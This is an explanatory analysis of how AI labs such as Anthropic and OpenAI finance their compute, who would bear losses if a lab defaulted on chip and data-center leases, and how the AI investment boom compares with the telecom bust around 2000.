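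Cutting training saves little at first, because the lab still owes rent on the chips. It saves more only if the lab can end contracts or avoid signing new ones. Leaving SpaceX would save Anthropic about $37 billion a year compared with keeping both agreements at full delivery. Rao also says Anthropic won't let its compute for developing models fall below a certain level, even when this makes it harder to serve customers. Customers leave quickly for better models, so a lab that cut training deeply would probably see its revenue fall instead of just growing more slowly.

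A lab is unlikely to fix a revenue shortfall by raising prices. A 10% increase raises revenue only if customers cut their use by less than about 9%. A lab with idle chips has more reason to lower prices, because it owes rent on the chips anyway and almost any extra sale helps. If several labs had ordered too much compute, they would all have this incentive, and prices could fall quickly.

Selling shares is easiest before growth slows. In its latest sale, in November, OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Deutscher, 2026). If it raised its whole expected $278 billion shortfall at that valuation, the new investors would own about 18% of the company. If the valuation had fallen by two-thirds, they would own about 40%. Some funding could also disappear if growth slowed. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets.

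### Who loses if a lab stops paying?

AI XPV Platform, for example, borrows money to buy the chips it leases to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, AI XPV would have almost no income to repay its loans. Its lenders would rely first on the chips, which they could lease to someone else or sell, and then on Broadcom's backstop of up to $29 billion.

The result depends mostly on what the chips are worth. For simplicity, suppose Anthropic defaults just after AI XPV has borrowed the full $34.5 billion, of which $30 billion is owed to protected lenders, who are repaid first, and $4.5 billion to unprotected lenders. Suppose also that Broadcom covers whatever the protected lenders can't recover, up to its limit.

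| Recovered from the chips | Broadcom pays | Protected lenders lose | Unprotected lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $5 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| $12 billion | $18 billion | $0 | $4.5 billion |
| $0 | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

The loan shrinks as Anthropic pays rent, so lenders would lose less from a later default. But the chips also lose value, and lenders would be selling them just after one of the largest users of such chips had failed.

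The landlords would have a separate problem, because Fluidstack would lose the income it uses to rent the buildings for these chips. If Fluidstack also stopped paying, the landlords' lenders would turn to Google's backstop. A building with a power connection should be easier to rent again than an old chip, unless there are too many data centers.

Oracle has taken on this kind of risk more directly. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reports that Oracle funded its OpenAI project partly by selling stock and bonds in November, and that suppliers provided further financing. Oracle can therefore finish the data centers, but it would still owe its bondholders and suppliers if OpenAI couldn't pay.

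### Why the losses would come together

Lenders usually protect themselves by lending to many borrowers. Suppose ten landlords each have a different tenant, and each tenant independently has a 5% chance of defaulting. The chance that at least half of the landlords lose their tenant is about one in 16,000. If all ten rent to the same lab, the chance that they all lose their tenant is one in 20.

AI lending is closer to the second case, because OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the contracts AIStockWire counts. The two labs also sell similar products to similar customers, so a slump in demand would probably hurt both.

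Some suppliers would lose in several ways at once. Amazon has $248 billion of contracts with the two labs and owns shares in both. If either lab failed, Amazon would lose a customer, part of its investment and a product it resells. Guarantees from suppliers are weakest when lenders need them most, because a supplier such as Broadcom would have to pay on its backstop just as its chip orders fell.

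A default could also stop healthy projects. If it made lenders afraid to lend to AI projects, neoclouds such as Nscale and Lambda might be unable to finance sites they had promised to build. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that leases and special-purpose companies change the form of the risk without removing it, and can make losses harder to foresee.

### How similar is this to the telecom bust?

In the five years after the Telecommunications Act of 1996, US telecom companies invested more than $500 billion, mostly borrowed, in fiber-optic cable, switches and wireless networks. They expected internet traffic to grow enormously. A popular claim was that it doubled every 100 days, or grew more than twelvefold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that traffic roughly doubled each year, except for a brief period in 1995 and 1996 when it did grow as fast as claimed.

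Even doubling would have been good for the industry if revenue had followed. But better equipment let each strand of fiber carry far more data, many companies had built along the same routes, and prices collapsed. Total US telecom revenue grew by less than 10% a year, to about $300 billion in 2001, and then leveled off. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history. (Accounting fraud had hidden how weak WorldCom was.)

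| | Telecom boom | AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| US investment | 1.1% of GDP at its peak | 3.6% of GDP a year, forecast for 2025–2032 |
| Growth in use | Traffic about doubled each year | Demand for tokens grew about tenfold a year, as of June 2026 |
| Growth in revenue | Less than 10% a year | OpenAI and Anthropic together grew 3.5-fold in under eight months |
| Useful life of the main asset | Decades for fiber | About five years for chips |

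The largest difference from the telecom boom is revenue, which has grown very quickly for the AI labs. Telecom companies also left most of their new fiber unused for years, while labs have been short of compute. Dylan Patel says some labs signed two- to three-year contracts for H100 chips at up to $2.40 an hour, although the chips cost only about $1.40 an hour to own and run. Much of the AI spending also comes from hyperscalers with large profits from other businesses, which few of the new telecom companies had.

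However, telecom's main problem could recur in AI. Uber's engineers now make nine times as many agent requests as in February for about the same total cost. If most customers did the same, use of AI could keep growing rapidly while revenue leveled off, as happened with internet traffic. The reports of unsold Nvidia servers in November also suggest that the shortage of compute may not last.

The short life of chips makes a bust shorter but more expensive for lenders. If companies stopped buying chips that last five years, they would lose about a fifth of their capacity each year, so a surplus would disappear fairly soon. But a chip that sits idle for three years has lost most of its useful life, while unused fiber kept its value much longer and later internet companies could use it cheaply.

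### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Investors were already worried about some of this in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported that the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists three worries: whether companies could finance their plans, whether AI spending would earn enough, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. Slower construction would hurt chipmakers and builders, but it would help companies that already own finished data centers by keeping compute scarce.

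Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the fall. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, November 19, as US share indexes reached their lowest level in seven months. That was 17% above what Anthropic had sold them for, reports Stan (2026) in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Unlike lenders, the buyers have no right to be repaid. If Anthropic's growth disappoints, the $81.3 billion they paid can cover its rent for a while, and they will lose money before its landlords and lenders do.
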